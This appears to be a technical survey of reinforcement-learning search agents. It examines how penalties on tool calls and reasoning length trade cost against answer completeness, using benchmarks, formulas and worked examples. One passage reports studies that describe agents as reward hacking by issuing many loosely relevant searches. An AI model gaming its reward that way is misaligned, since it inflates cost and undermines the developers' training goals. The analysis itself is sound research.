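# Penalties on Reasoning Length and Search Steps in Tool-Using Language Models: Economy of Steps and Completeness of Answers

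## Tool-using models, what their steps cost, and how their answers are scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On its own, it can use only what it learned in training, which is often outdated or incomplete. A tool-using model can also write requests for a program to run code, open a web page or query a search engine. The program adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. These steps take time and money, as does the long reasoning that reasoning models write before they answer. Developers have therefore tried training models with a reward that falls as they use more words, steps or tool calls. Such a penalty can reduce unnecessary work on easy questions, but on hard ones it can teach a model to stop before it has found what the answer needs.

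Most of the controlled experiments use search agents, usually built on open models of roughly 1 to 30 billion parameters. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these agents from older retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches once and the model answers from the documents it finds. A search agent decides when to search and what to ask, and it can search again based on what it has read. This alternation of reasoning and searching is called retrieval-augmented reasoning.

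### The search-agent loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presented the design that later papers treat as standard. Its prompt instructs the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to search as often as it wants when it lacks some knowledge, and to answer briefly once it needs no more information.

1. The model writes some reasoning, then a query between two special markers.
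2. The program halts the model, sends the query to a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and pastes the three best-matching passages into the text.
3. The model reads on from there and either searches again or writes an answer between another pair of markers.

If the model neither searches nor answers, the program inserts a prompt to rethink. The run ends when the model answers or after four actions. An answer counts as an action, so a run that ends with an answer can include at most three searches.

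In one of the printed runs, the agent was asked for the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. It searched for the fragrance and found Britney Spears, then searched for her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. This is a multi-hop question, one whose answer joins facts from two or more documents, and the agent had to find the first fact before it could look up the second. It then ran a third search, on the location of McComb, which added nothing it needed. Jin and colleagues interpret that search as self-verification. In terms of cost, it is over-search, a search made after the model could already answer. The first two searches were clearly useful, since a model trained in the same way but without a search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston.

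### Training by reward

The model learns to search through reinforcement learning, without examples of good searches. It attempts a question, usually several times with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely, and repeats this over thousands of questions. Search-R1 gives a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of query quality or the number of searches. The update excludes the retrieved passages because the model did not write them. When Jin and colleagues included them, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

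An algorithm that reinforces "better" attempts needs something to compare them with. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict the reward; it reinforces whatever beats the prediction and caps the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. With $G$ attempts and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the advantage

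$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

and every token the model wrote in that attempt moves up or down in likelihood according to $A_i$.

Search-R1's GRPO runs use five attempts per question. If two are right, the mean reward is 0.4, and the right attempts get advantages of about +1.22 and the wrong ones about −0.82. If all five are right, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Suppose each search now lowers the reward by 0.01, and the five right attempts use one, two, two, two and three searches. The rewards differ only slightly, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences, so the one-search attempt gets about +1.58 and the three-search attempt about −1.58. A penalty of 0.1 per search would give exactly the same advantages. So even a tiny penalty determines the whole update on a question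 where all attempts succeed or all fail, but it has little effect where some succeed and some fail.

The choice of training algorithm alone can change results. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO but could collapse late in training, while PPO stayed stable. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, PPO averaged 0.431 and GRPO 0.350. With the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, GRPO was slightly ahead, at 0.336 to PPO's 0.325. Comparisons of penalties across papers therefore need to account for differences in algorithm.

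### Why correctness alone favors more searching

Suppose a model would be right 60% of the time if it answered now and 61% of the time after one more search. Under Search-R1, that search raises the expected reward by 0.01, and the reward has no penalty for searching, so training pushes the model toward making it. The number of searches per question did rise during Search-R1's training, though much of the increase was useful, since accuracy rose too.

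Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Forward and Backward*, take a harsher view and call the resulting behavior reward hacking, because the model issues many loosely relevant queries on the chance that one returns something useful. *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, which introduced a well-known penalty on tool calls, adds that a model trained this way may come to rely on the tool for things it could have worked out itself. "Hacking" seems a strong word for behavior that the reward encourages.

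Even without a penalty, the cap on actions and the harm that search results can do both limit the habit. When Jin and colleagues pasted in five passages per search instead of three, the average score dropped from 0.431 to 0.400, which they attributed to irrelevant text.

### What a penalty can count

A penalty can be based on the number of reasoning tokens, reasoning steps, or tool calls. In a search agent, a reasoning step is the stretch of reasoning between one tool result and the next. In a chain without tools, where a step ends is a matter of convention. The Curious run contains three calls and four reasoning steps, but the agent could have made the same three calls with half the words or five times as many.

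Reasoning length and the number of searches can move in opposite directions. During Search-R1's first 100 training updates, responses got sharply shorter as the model dropped filler. They then got longer, mainly because the model searched more and the retrieved passages added length. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) describes two habits among tool-using models: short thinking with frequent calls, and longer thinking with fewer calls. The study's strongest models had the second habit, and more than 70% of their calls succeeded. This is a correlation, and stronger models may just think better, but it is a reason to worry that penalizing reasoning length could lead models to make more calls.

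A call is also dearer than it looks. *Agent-Omit* (2026) split up the tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model, used in a simulated online shop: 45.1% went on the model's thoughts, 52.2% on what the tools sent back, and only 2.7% on the actions themselves. And the results do not go away. They stay in the context, the text the model works from, and the model has to process that text again on every later turn. Let $C_t$ be the tokens it reads at turn $t$, $o_j$ the tokens it wrote at turn $j$ and $r_j$ the tokens the tool returned after it. Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, writes

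$$C_t = C_0 + \sum_{j<t} (o_j + r_j)$$

so whatever arrives at turn $j$ counts again at each turn that follows.

In an invented but realistic example, the question and instructions take 200 tokens, the model writes 100 tokens per turn, and each search result takes 500, the maximum in Search-R1. An agent that searches three times and then answers reads 200, 800, 1,400 and 2,000 tokens on its four turns, for a total of 4,400. Without the third search it reads 2,400, so a 500-token result has added 2,000 tokens of reading. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) states the general rule that the prompt grows linearly with the number of calls, while the running total grows quadratically.

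Caching reduces this cost considerably. A server can store text it has already processed, and providers typically charge about a tenth of the normal price for reusing it. In 600 runs by coding agents, Kumar calculated that 98.6% of input tokens would come from the cache, and that ignoring the discount overstated costs roughly sevenfold. Even so, the number of turns explained 84% of the variance in (log) cost, against 4% for the average size of a tool result. Those runs had medians of 60 to 134 turns, and part of the relationship follows from how cost is defined, so the 84% figure does not carry over to an agent that stops at three searches.

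Reasoning text, by contrast, compounds in cost only if the system keeps it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) points out that a service that hides the reasoning and then discards it charges for those tokens once. Search-R1 keeps everything. In *RECON*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put a small summarizing model between the search engine and the agent, which cut the context by 35% and raised the average score by 14.5% for a 3-billion-parameter agent and 3.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. They also allowed more passages and more calls, so the summaries may not explain all of the improvement, but it seems that some of the cost of a search can be removed without penalizing searches.

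### Benchmarks

Many papers use the seven test sets from Search-R1. Three consist mostly of single-hop questions, which one document can answer. These are Natural Questions (NQ), drawn from real search queries; TriviaQA; and PopQA. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) built PopQA by turning facts from the Wikidata database into questions and recording how popular each subject is. The other four sets are multi-hop. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers that Jin and colleagues measured with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, which they trained only on NQ and HotpotQA. The set sizes come from Xu and colleagues, except for the size of 2WikiMultiHopQA, which comes from *ConRAG* (2026).

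| Benchmark | Hops | Questions | No search | One search first (RAG) | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | mostly 1 | 3,610 | 13.4% | 34.9% | 48.0% |
| TriviaQA | mostly 1 | 11,313 | 40.8% | 58.5% | 63.8% |
| PopQA | 1 | 14,267 | 14.0% | 39.2% | 45.7% |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 7,405 | 18.3% | 29.9% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2–4 | 12,576 | 25.0% | 23.5% | 38.2% |
| MuSiQue | 2–4 | 2,417 | 3.1% | 5.8% | 19.6% |
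| Bamboogle | 2 | 125 | 12.0% | 20.8% | 43.2% |

On TriviaQA the model answers two in five questions correctly without searching, so a penalty can remove searches it doesn't need. On MuSiQue a single search barely helps. Bamboogle has so few questions that each one changes the score by 0.8 points, so small differences there mean little.

A question may need fewer searches than its hop count suggests. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, collected 113,000 questions meant to require several Wikipedia documents. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) examined 100 of the type that links two paragraphs by a shared name and found that only 27 needed more than one hop, though readers had just ten paragraphs to choose from, which is easier than open search. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) designed the questions in *MuSiQue* to prevent such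 shortcuts. They chained single-hop questions together and kept a chain only if each link depended on the answer before it, as in asking which currency people use in the place where a certain man died.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests longer work with 466 everyday questions that call for browsing, reading files and other tools. *AIOS* (2024) describes GAIA's three levels as up to five steps, five to ten, and long sequences with varied tools. Agents with similar scores can differ widely in cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports runs on 165 of the questions with the same agent program, in which Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% for $666 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122. The scores differ by one question. Part of the difference in cost comes from Opus's higher price per token, so it does not measure wasted steps alone.

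### Scores

Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is the same string as the reference, apart from trivial differences such as capitals, and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the agent had answered "McComb" to the Curious question, it would have scored 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1, because every word it gave was right but it gave only half the words in the reference.

Two more scores measure economy of steps. Search depth is the number of searches before the answer. Tool productivity, which *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* introduced, is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls over a whole test set. Productivity can rise while accuracy falls. An agent that gets 40 of 100 questions right with 200 calls has a productivity of 0.2, while one that gets 36 right with 90 calls has a productivity of 0.4. The paper reports cutting calls by up to 68.3%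 and raising productivity by up to 215.4%. A 68.3% cut in calls with unchanged accuracy is enough to raise productivity by about 215%. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports exact match and average tool calls alongside productivity, so readers can see which of the two changed.

All of these scores, including GAIA's, depend on a short reference answer. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) notes that each GAIA question has a single correct answer and is scored by exact match, which measures correctness but not completeness. An agent that guessed "McComb, Mississippi" from memory would earn the same 1 as an agent that found both documents, although the guessing agent's evidence coverage, the share of the needed facts it had retrieved, would be zero. A two-word answer also gives an agent almost nothing to leave out, so these benchmarks would mostly not detect a penalty that made agents skip the third relevant study or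 the exception to a rule.

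## How many searches a question needs

A penalty on searches does no harm if it removes only the searches an agent could have done without. Which ones those are depends on the minimal sufficient depth, the smallest number of searches after which a given model can answer a given question correctly. For a question $q$ and a model $M$,

$$d^*(q, M) = \min\{\,t \ge 0 : M \text{ answers } q \text{ correctly after its first } t \text{ searches}\,\}$$

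and $d^*$ has no value if no number of searches is enough. An agent that stops after $T$ searches has over-searched if $T > d^*$ and under-searched if $T < d^*$. In the run about the fragrance Curious, $d^*$ was 2 and $T$ was 3. A model that already knew the fragrance was Britney Spears's would have needed only one search, for her birthplace.

*AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026) and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measure the number of searches a question needs in nearly the same way. Both have the model answer after each search, using only what it has read so far, and count the searches up to the first correct answer. This makes over-search easy to detect, because a long run contains all its shorter versions. Under-search is harder to detect, because when an agent stops after two searches with a wrong answer, the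 log doesn't show whether a third would have helped or whether the model would have failed however many times it searched.

### Forcing a model to search a set number of times

Sun and colleagues told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to search exactly $k$ times, with $k$ from zero to four, to see what happens past the point where an agent would stop by itself. On Natural Questions, the model was near its best after one search, and further searches added little. On the two-hop Bamboogle, accuracy rose until the third search and then fell. The share of questions the model could already answer before its last search rose on both sets once the model searched more than was useful, and it rose more steeply on Bamboogle. So even the best fixed depth for a test set is too deep for some of its questions and too shallow for others.

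*Hierarchical Abstract Tree for Cross-Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found a similar curve with a different retrieval system. On multi-hop questions, the first extra retrieval brought most of the gain, and later ones helped little or made results worse.

Sun and colleagues then gave the same Bamboogle questions to models of three sizes and found that the best number of searches differed between them. The 3B model kept improving up to the largest number they tried. The 7B model did best with two searches and the 14B model with three, and both became less accurate when prompted to search more.

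The peaks do not follow model size, which is slight evidence against the idea that stronger models simply need fewer searches. A 14B model knows more than a 7B model, but it may also write better follow-up queries and learn something from a third result that the smaller model could not use. The pattern could also be due to chance, since Bamboogle is so small. The experiment is good evidence that the number of searches needed depends on the model, but weaker evidence about how.

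Whether a question needs any search depends on the model. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, found that Qwen2.5-3B answered 44.9% of TriviaQA without searching and the 7B version 55.7%. At least one question in ten therefore needed a search with the smaller model but not with the larger one. The number of searches needed also changes as a model trains. In one of their reinforcement-learning runs, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A label such as "this question needs two searches", assigned before training, can therefore be out of date by the end of it.

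Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to a proprietary model in *To Call or Not to Call*. They asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other entities, once without web search and once with a compulsory search. In hindsight, searching was the better choice in 61% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, and in 39% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without searching, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.94 when the better option was chosen in hindsight for each case. Some of the gain from choosing in hindsight is luck, because taking the better of two noisy scores inflates the result, but searching every time was clearly a poor use of the tool.

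Counting hops does not solve the problem. In *SciExplore* (2026), a benchmark of scientific search tasks, questions with more hops were not consistently harder for the models.

### Why extra results can lower accuracy

Each new search result gives the model a chance to change its answer, for better or worse. Suppose the model currently has a share $p$ of the questions right, and one more search fixes a wrong answer with probability $f$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$. Accuracy then changes by

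$$\Delta = f(1-p) - s\,p$$

which is negative once $p > f/(f+s)$. With $f = 0.10$ and $s = 0.05$, a model at 40% gains 4 points from another search and a model at 75% loses 1.25. The more a model already has right, the more it has to lose. In addition, $f$ tends to shrink with depth, because the questions still wrong after three searches are the hard ones. This would account for Sun and colleagues' observation that accuracy fell more sharply for the stronger models.

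Searching often makes good answers worse. Wu, Lee and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's descriptions got worse after the compulsory search for 48 (32%) of the 150 entities it had described almost without error from memory. Its descriptions improved for 154 (44%) of the other 350. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a set of 252 questions about images, search corrected 33 of a large Qwen model's errors and introduced 28 new ones.

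Search can hurt an answer by distracting the model, the same effect that lowered Search-R1's score when each search returned five passages instead of three. Later searches can also entrench an early mistake. *NoteVQA* describes agents that settled on a wrong hypothesis and then searched for support, without looking for anything that might contradict it. Such an agent can search many times and only become more certain. Runs in which search helped averaged 6.91 searches and runs in which it hurt averaged 7.11, so the number of searches is not a useful warning sign.

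Extra searches do the most harm on questions that have no answer. Xie and colleagues built a test set in which half the questions are unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", and the model should decline to answer them. They raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on the answerable half peaked at around seven searches, but the share of unanswerable questions the model correctly declined fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. Overall accuracy was 57.4% with no search, 60.85% with up to three searches and 60.05% with up to nineteen, while the token-equivalents used per correct response rose from 722 to 9,120. They attribute this to documents mostly recording what people know. Only 13–22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer, so the models responded to a failed search by searching again.

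### How often agents search too much or too little

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two search agents built on Qwen2.5-7B, Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, on four multi-hop test sets and judged each step separately. To detect over-search, they cut each log just before a query and had the agent answer that sub-question from its own knowledge and what it had already read. They counted the search as unnecessary if a judge model found this answer equivalent to the one the agent gave after searching. By this test, 20.2% of R1-Searcher's searches and 27.7% of Search-R1's were unnecessary.

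Under-search was measured at the steps where the agent reasoned without searching, by comparing its conclusion with a reference answer from GPT-4o. R1-Searcher was wrong in 63% of these steps and Search-R1 in 34%.

The two rates don't show whether under-search is the bigger problem, because over-search is measured as a share of searches and under-search as a share of steps without a search. Both measures are also imprecise. A search that leaves a wrong answer unchanged counts as over-search, even if the agent needed a better query. Every error in a step without a search counts as under-search, including logical errors that no document would have fixed. The rates do show that the same agent makes many mistakes of both kinds, so pushing its search count up or down will make one kind worse.

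Wu, Zhang and colleagues also compared the number of searches with the number of hops assigned by the dataset's makers. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 searched more often than there were hops on 51.2% of questions, against 10.6% for R1-Searcher. Search-R1 got 17% of those questions right, compared with 31% where searches and hops matched. Much of this gap probably exists because agents keep searching when they can't find something, rather than because extra searching hurts. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on the same questions. Those that answered correctly made 14 fewer searches on average, and their recall of the key documents was 54 points higher. The study treats long searching as a symptom of failure at least as much as a cause. In *Search-P1* (2026), successful runs clustered at one search on single-hop questions and two on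 multi-hop ones, and failed runs more often took three or more.

If the extra searches are a symptom, changing the limit should have little effect on accuracy. Results from *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark of Korean web-browsing questions, roughly fit this prediction. Doubling the limit from 10 searches to 20 lowered accuracy by 1 point for one model and raised it by 4 points for another.

Some agents don't search more when a question requires it. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (2026), stronger agents made more searches as questions got harder, but Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B made about the same number regardless of difficulty. Most of the open models tended to answer without enough evidence.

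For longer tasks, *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed diagnosis of unnecessary tool calls. It examines 221 runs on GAIA from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters, which could search, fetch pages, run Python and read files. A judge model marked each call as removable if the agent could have dropped it, or merged it into a neighboring call, without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. At least one call was removable in 183 runs (82.8%), and 68.0% of all calls were removable. The larger model did only slightly better, with a removable call in 80.2% of its runs, compared with 85.7% for the smaller one.

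Ye and colleagues sorted the waste into three kinds. A run can show more than one kind, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of waste | What happens | Share of the 183 runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | The agent wanders off topic, rechecks a settled fact, or splits one lookup into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated call | The agent makes nearly the same call again and gets nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
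| Evidence gap | A useful clue appears, and the agent ignores it and searches elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The most common waste is thus the least associated with failure. The 42.2% in the first row is lower than the same two models' error rates in separate runs on GAIA's validation questions, which were about 60% and 49%. Rechecking a fact costs money but seems to do little damage. Repetition is worse partly because it can continue until the agent reaches its 20-call limit without answering.

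An evidence gap is under-search within a long run. In one of the printed runs, the 9B model used all 20 calls and gave no answer, and only 5 of the calls advanced the task. Six of its searches returned a link to a World Bank table with the yearly figures the question asked about, but the model never opened it. Based on the number of calls alone, this run would be classified as over-search, even though it lacked the call to open that link.

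The 68.0% figure does not mean that these models could have managed with a third of their calls, because the judge worked in hindsight and merging three lookups into one takes a better query than the model may be able to write. The 9B model probably needed more calls than the judge kept. Still, some calls were unnecessary. On one GAIA question, the 27B model found the right page with its second call and then made 13 more. After training with a reward that weighs the number of calls against an estimate of how many each task needs, it answered the same question correctly with 3 calls.

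### Lucky answers and better search engines

The definition of minimal sufficient depth checks the answer and ignores the evidence, so a lucky guess passes. Sun and colleagues print a case in which the question was what kind of actor Katie Sagona is known as, "because she was a child acting on stage or in motion pictures or television". Their agent searched once and got pages about Danielle Savre, Katie Wright and Katie Holmes. It then stated that it had found the information and answered "child actor", which matches the reference. They present the run as a success for shallow searching. But the answer was sitting in the wording of the question, and none of the three pages was about Sagona, so the agent had an evidence coverage of zero. By the formula, one search was sufficient here. (Zero might have been.)

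Guessing also biases the measurement downward. Suppose a model with no evidence guesses right one time in five and is asked for an answer at each of five depths. If the guesses were independent, the chance of at least one correct guess would be $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%, and the depth of the first one would be recorded as the depth the question needs. Real guesses by one model resemble each other, so the bias is smaller than this. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be right for the wrong reasons or switch between right and wrong answers, and they use the measure only as an illustration. On questions that models got right, it gave an average of 0.364 searches needed, compared with 0.620 made. Tang and colleagues reduce the problem by sampling several unaided attempts and classing a question as needing no search only if a minimum number succeed. This filters out lucky guesses but not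 answers that leak from the question, because the model will give those every time.

The other hard case is a change of search engine. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of hard browsing questions, replacing a keyword-based search engine with one that matches by meaning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. It also cut about one to three searches per question for most of the proprietary models. A retriever trained for search agents in *Agentic-R* (2026) reduced the number of searches by about 10% on HotpotQA and 15% on TriviaQA compared with an earlier retriever. The agent in *R²-Searcher* (2026) searched more often when each search returned one document instead of three. These studies counted only the searches made, but since accuracy held or rose with the better engines, the number needed very likely fell too.

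Even with the same search engine, the number of searches a question needs can depend on how the query is worded. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) describes an agent whose third search returned the same useless passage as before. The agent then put the date from the question back into its query and found the right document on the fourth search. With that date in the first query, one search might have been enough. On 18 of the study's 120 questions, the key document turned up only after the first round of searching, so a strict limit of one search would have missed it.

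Strictly, $d^*$ depends on a third argument, the search tool, so a value measured with one engine may not hold for another. In *K-BrowseComp*, switching from one commercial search service to another, with the budget fixed at 10 searches, lowered one model's accuracy by 12 points and raised a second model's by 3.

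## How a penalty enters the reward, and when it makes stopping early pay

While working, an agent cannot look up the minimum number of searches a question needs. After each search, it can answer or continue, each with some chance of being right, and training moves it toward the choice that earns more reward on average. Whether a penalty removes only wasted searches therefore depends on how quickly the chance of a correct answer grows with further searches and how the reward combines correctness with the penalty.

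### Four forms of penalty

Let $a$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ be the number of searches the agent made.

| Form | Reward | What a wrong answer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | $a - \lambda n$ | Less with every search |
| Gated | $a \cdot U(n)$ | 0 |
| Relative to the shortest correct attempt | $a \cdot U(n, \hat d)$ | 0 |
| Relative to a fixed budget | $a \cdot U(n/B)$ | 0 |

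$\lambda$ is the penalty per search, and $U$ is an efficiency factor that falls as the number of searches grows. The reference $\hat d$ is the fewest searches in any correct attempt at the same question, and $B$ is a number the developer assigns to each question before training.

Most of the gated designs were first applied to reasoning text. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) gives a correct answer a reward of $1 - \alpha f$, where $f$ runs from 0 to 1 and compares the length of the attempt with that of the other correct attempts at the same question. Since $\alpha$ is below 1, a long correct answer still earns more than any wrong one. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small coding agent, does not penalize the first $N$ tokens and gives a longer success of $n$ tokens a reward of $1 - \alpha \ln(n/N)$. *Correct, Concise and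 Complete* (2026) compares length penalties including a hard cutoff, which in effect multiplies the reward by 1 up to the limit and by 0 beyond it. Search-R1's cap of four actions has much the same effect on searches.

### The stopping rule

Let $p(n)$ be the chance that the agent answers correctly if it stops after $n$ searches. With an additive price, its expected reward is $p(n) - \lambda n$, so one more search pays only if

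$$p(n+1) - p(n) > \lambda$$

With a gated factor the expected reward is $p(n)\,U(n)$, and one more search pays only if

$$\frac{p(n+1)}{p(n)} > \frac{U(n)}{U(n+1)}$$

So an additive price requires a gain of so many percentage points, and a gated factor requires a proportional gain. Going from 2% to 5% is only three points, but it multiplies the chance of success by 2.5. Rearranging the gated condition gives

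$$p(n+1) - p(n) > p(n+1)\left(1 - \frac{U(n+1)}{U(n)}\right)$$

which has the same shape as the additive rule, except that the price is now a share of the agent's chance of being right. The agent pays only when it succeeds, so on a question it will probably fail, searching is nearly free.

A search can also be worth making for the sake of the next one. In the run about the fragrance Curious, the first search found the singer and left her birthplace unknown. Stopping is therefore right only if no later point beats the current one. Going on pays if, for at least one $k \ge 1$,

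$$\frac{p(n+k) - p(n)}{k} > \lambda \;\;\text{(additive)} \qquad \frac{p(n+k)}{p(n)} > \frac{U(n)}{U(n+k)} \;\;\text{(gated)}$$

*Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the additive versions for a related problem, in which a system decides how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent before it starts. It connects this problem to Weitzman's 1979 model of costly search, where someone pays to open boxes one at a time and must decide when to stop. It also shows that knowing the exact probability that the current tools are enough isn't sufficient to decide whether to stop. Two agents can both have a 60% chance of being right, yet one should continue because its next search will probably complete its evidence, while the other should stop.

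Unlike the system in that problem, a search agent reads each result before it decides again. The same rule applies with updated numbers, where $p(n)$ is the agent's chance of being right given what it has read so far.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. On an easy question, the chances of a correct answer after 0, 1, 2 and 3 searches are 0.45, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.81. On a hard one they are 0.02, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.60, because the agent usually needs all the evidence to answer correctly. The table shows the expected reward with an additive penalty of 0.2 per search and with a gated factor of $1 - 0.2n$.

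| Searches | Easy: $p$ | Easy: additive | Easy: gated | Hard: $p$ | Hard: additive | Hard: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.02 | **0.02** | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.80 | **0.60** | **0.64** | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.12 | −0.28 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.00 | **0.24** |

Both penalties lead to one search on the easy question, as they should. On the hard question, the additive penalty gives the highest reward for giving up at once, which lowers accuracy from a possible 60% to 2%. The gated factor gives the highest reward for three searches.

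The additive penalty only narrowly favors not searching. Three searches bring an average gain of 0.193 each, just under the penalty per search. If the penalty were 0.19, three searches would have an expected reward of 0.03, against 0.02 for none, but one search would have −0.14 and two −0.26. An agent that rarely searches three times would seldom receive the higher reward during training, and its attempts with one or two searches would usually earn less than not searching. With the gated factor, each additional search raises the reward, so an agent can learn to search three times by adding one search at a time.

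### Where gating fails

Gating still favors searching on the hard question because the chance of success starts near zero and then multiplies. In another invented example, searching helps slowly, and the chances of success after zero, one, two and three searches are 0.30, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.48. Three searches would add 18 points of accuracy, but the gated factor $1 - 0.2n$ gives expected rewards of 0.30, 0.29, 0.25 and 0.19, so the agent does best by not searching. The first search multiplies its chance of success by 1.2, which is less than the 1.25 the rule requires.

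Also, because the chance of success cannot exceed 1, no search can raise the expected reward of an agent that is already likely enough to be right from memory. With the factor $1 - 0.2n$, an agent with an 80% chance of being right from memory gets at least as much reward by answering straight away, even if one search would make it certain to be right, although one in five of its immediate answers would be wrong.

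Both problems come more from the steepness of the penalty than from its form. The gentler factor $1 - 0.05n$ and an additive penalty of 0.05 per search both lead to one search on the easy question and three on each of the other two. But a developer has to choose the size of the penalty without seeing the curves, and it has to be larger than the gain from useless searches and smaller than the gain from slow, useful ones. If those ranges overlap, no single penalty is right for every question. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, similarly find a fixed penalty on reasoning length too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones.

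A factor that falls to zero causes a further problem. With $1 - 0.2n$, a correct answer after five searches gets the same reward as a wrong one. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes this problem for reasoning text, where too high a coefficient brings the reward for a long correct answer close to zero. The model then becomes less likely to produce such answers, and accuracy collapses once responses get shorter than the model needs.

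### The OTC reward

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, designed the best-known gated penalty on tool calls, OTC (optimal tool calls). They multiply the usual correctness reward by a factor that depends on the number of calls, $m$. In the PPO version the factor is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \cos\left(\frac{m\pi}{2m + c}\right)$$

The factor falls more slowly when the constant $c$ is larger. Wang and colleagues set $c$ to the limit on calls, which was 4 in their search experiments. The factor is 1 with no calls and approaches 0 as calls accumulate, but it never reaches 0, so a correct answer always receives some reward.

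PPO normally sees only one attempt per question in each update, so it cannot compare attempts as GRPO does. The GRPO version of the reward takes $\hat d$, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the question, as an estimate of how many calls are needed. If $\hat d$ is 0, the factor is the same cosine as before. Otherwise, the formula in the paper simplifies to

$$r_{\text{tool}} = \sin\left(\frac{m\pi}{m + \hat d}\right)$$

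which is 1 when $m = \hat d$ and falls on either side. The two versions are more alike than they look. If $k = m - \hat d$ is the number of extra calls, the sine equals $\cos\left(k\pi/(2k + 4\hat d)\right)$. This is the PPO formula applied to the extra calls only, with $c = 4\hat d$, so it gets more lenient as the question needs more searches.

| Calls in a correct attempt | PPO, $c = 4$ | GRPO, $\hat d = 0$ | GRPO, $\hat d = 1$ | GRPO, $\hat d = 2$ |
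|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

(The last column has no entry for one call because a correct attempt with one call would bring $\hat d$ down to 1.)

An earlier version of the paper, which Wang and colleagues described as an ongoing project, uses the same two curves, one that falls with each call and one that peaks at the reference. It also multiplies them by correctness.

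Under the PPO formula, a first search raises the reward if it multiplies the chance of success by more than 1.15. The threshold is 1.22 for the second search, 1.20 for the third and 1.18 for the fourth, so the second is the hardest to justify. On the invented questions, the reward is highest with one search for the easy question and three for the hard one. On the slow, steady question, one search earns slightly more than none (0.312 against 0.300), and the agent still misses 12 of the 18 points it could have gained. An agent at least 87% likely to be right from memory has no reason to search.

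### The rule on a measured curve

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) gave a Search-R1 agent fixed search budgets on 200 questions and recorded exact match at each budget. The other columns use these measured accuracies in the rule, with three different penalties.

| Searches | Exact match | Additive, 0.05 per search | Gated, $1 - 0.2n$ | OTC for PPO, $c = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
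| 1 | 34.0% | 0.290 | **0.272** | 0.294 |
| 2 | 43.0% | **0.330** | 0.258 | **0.304** |
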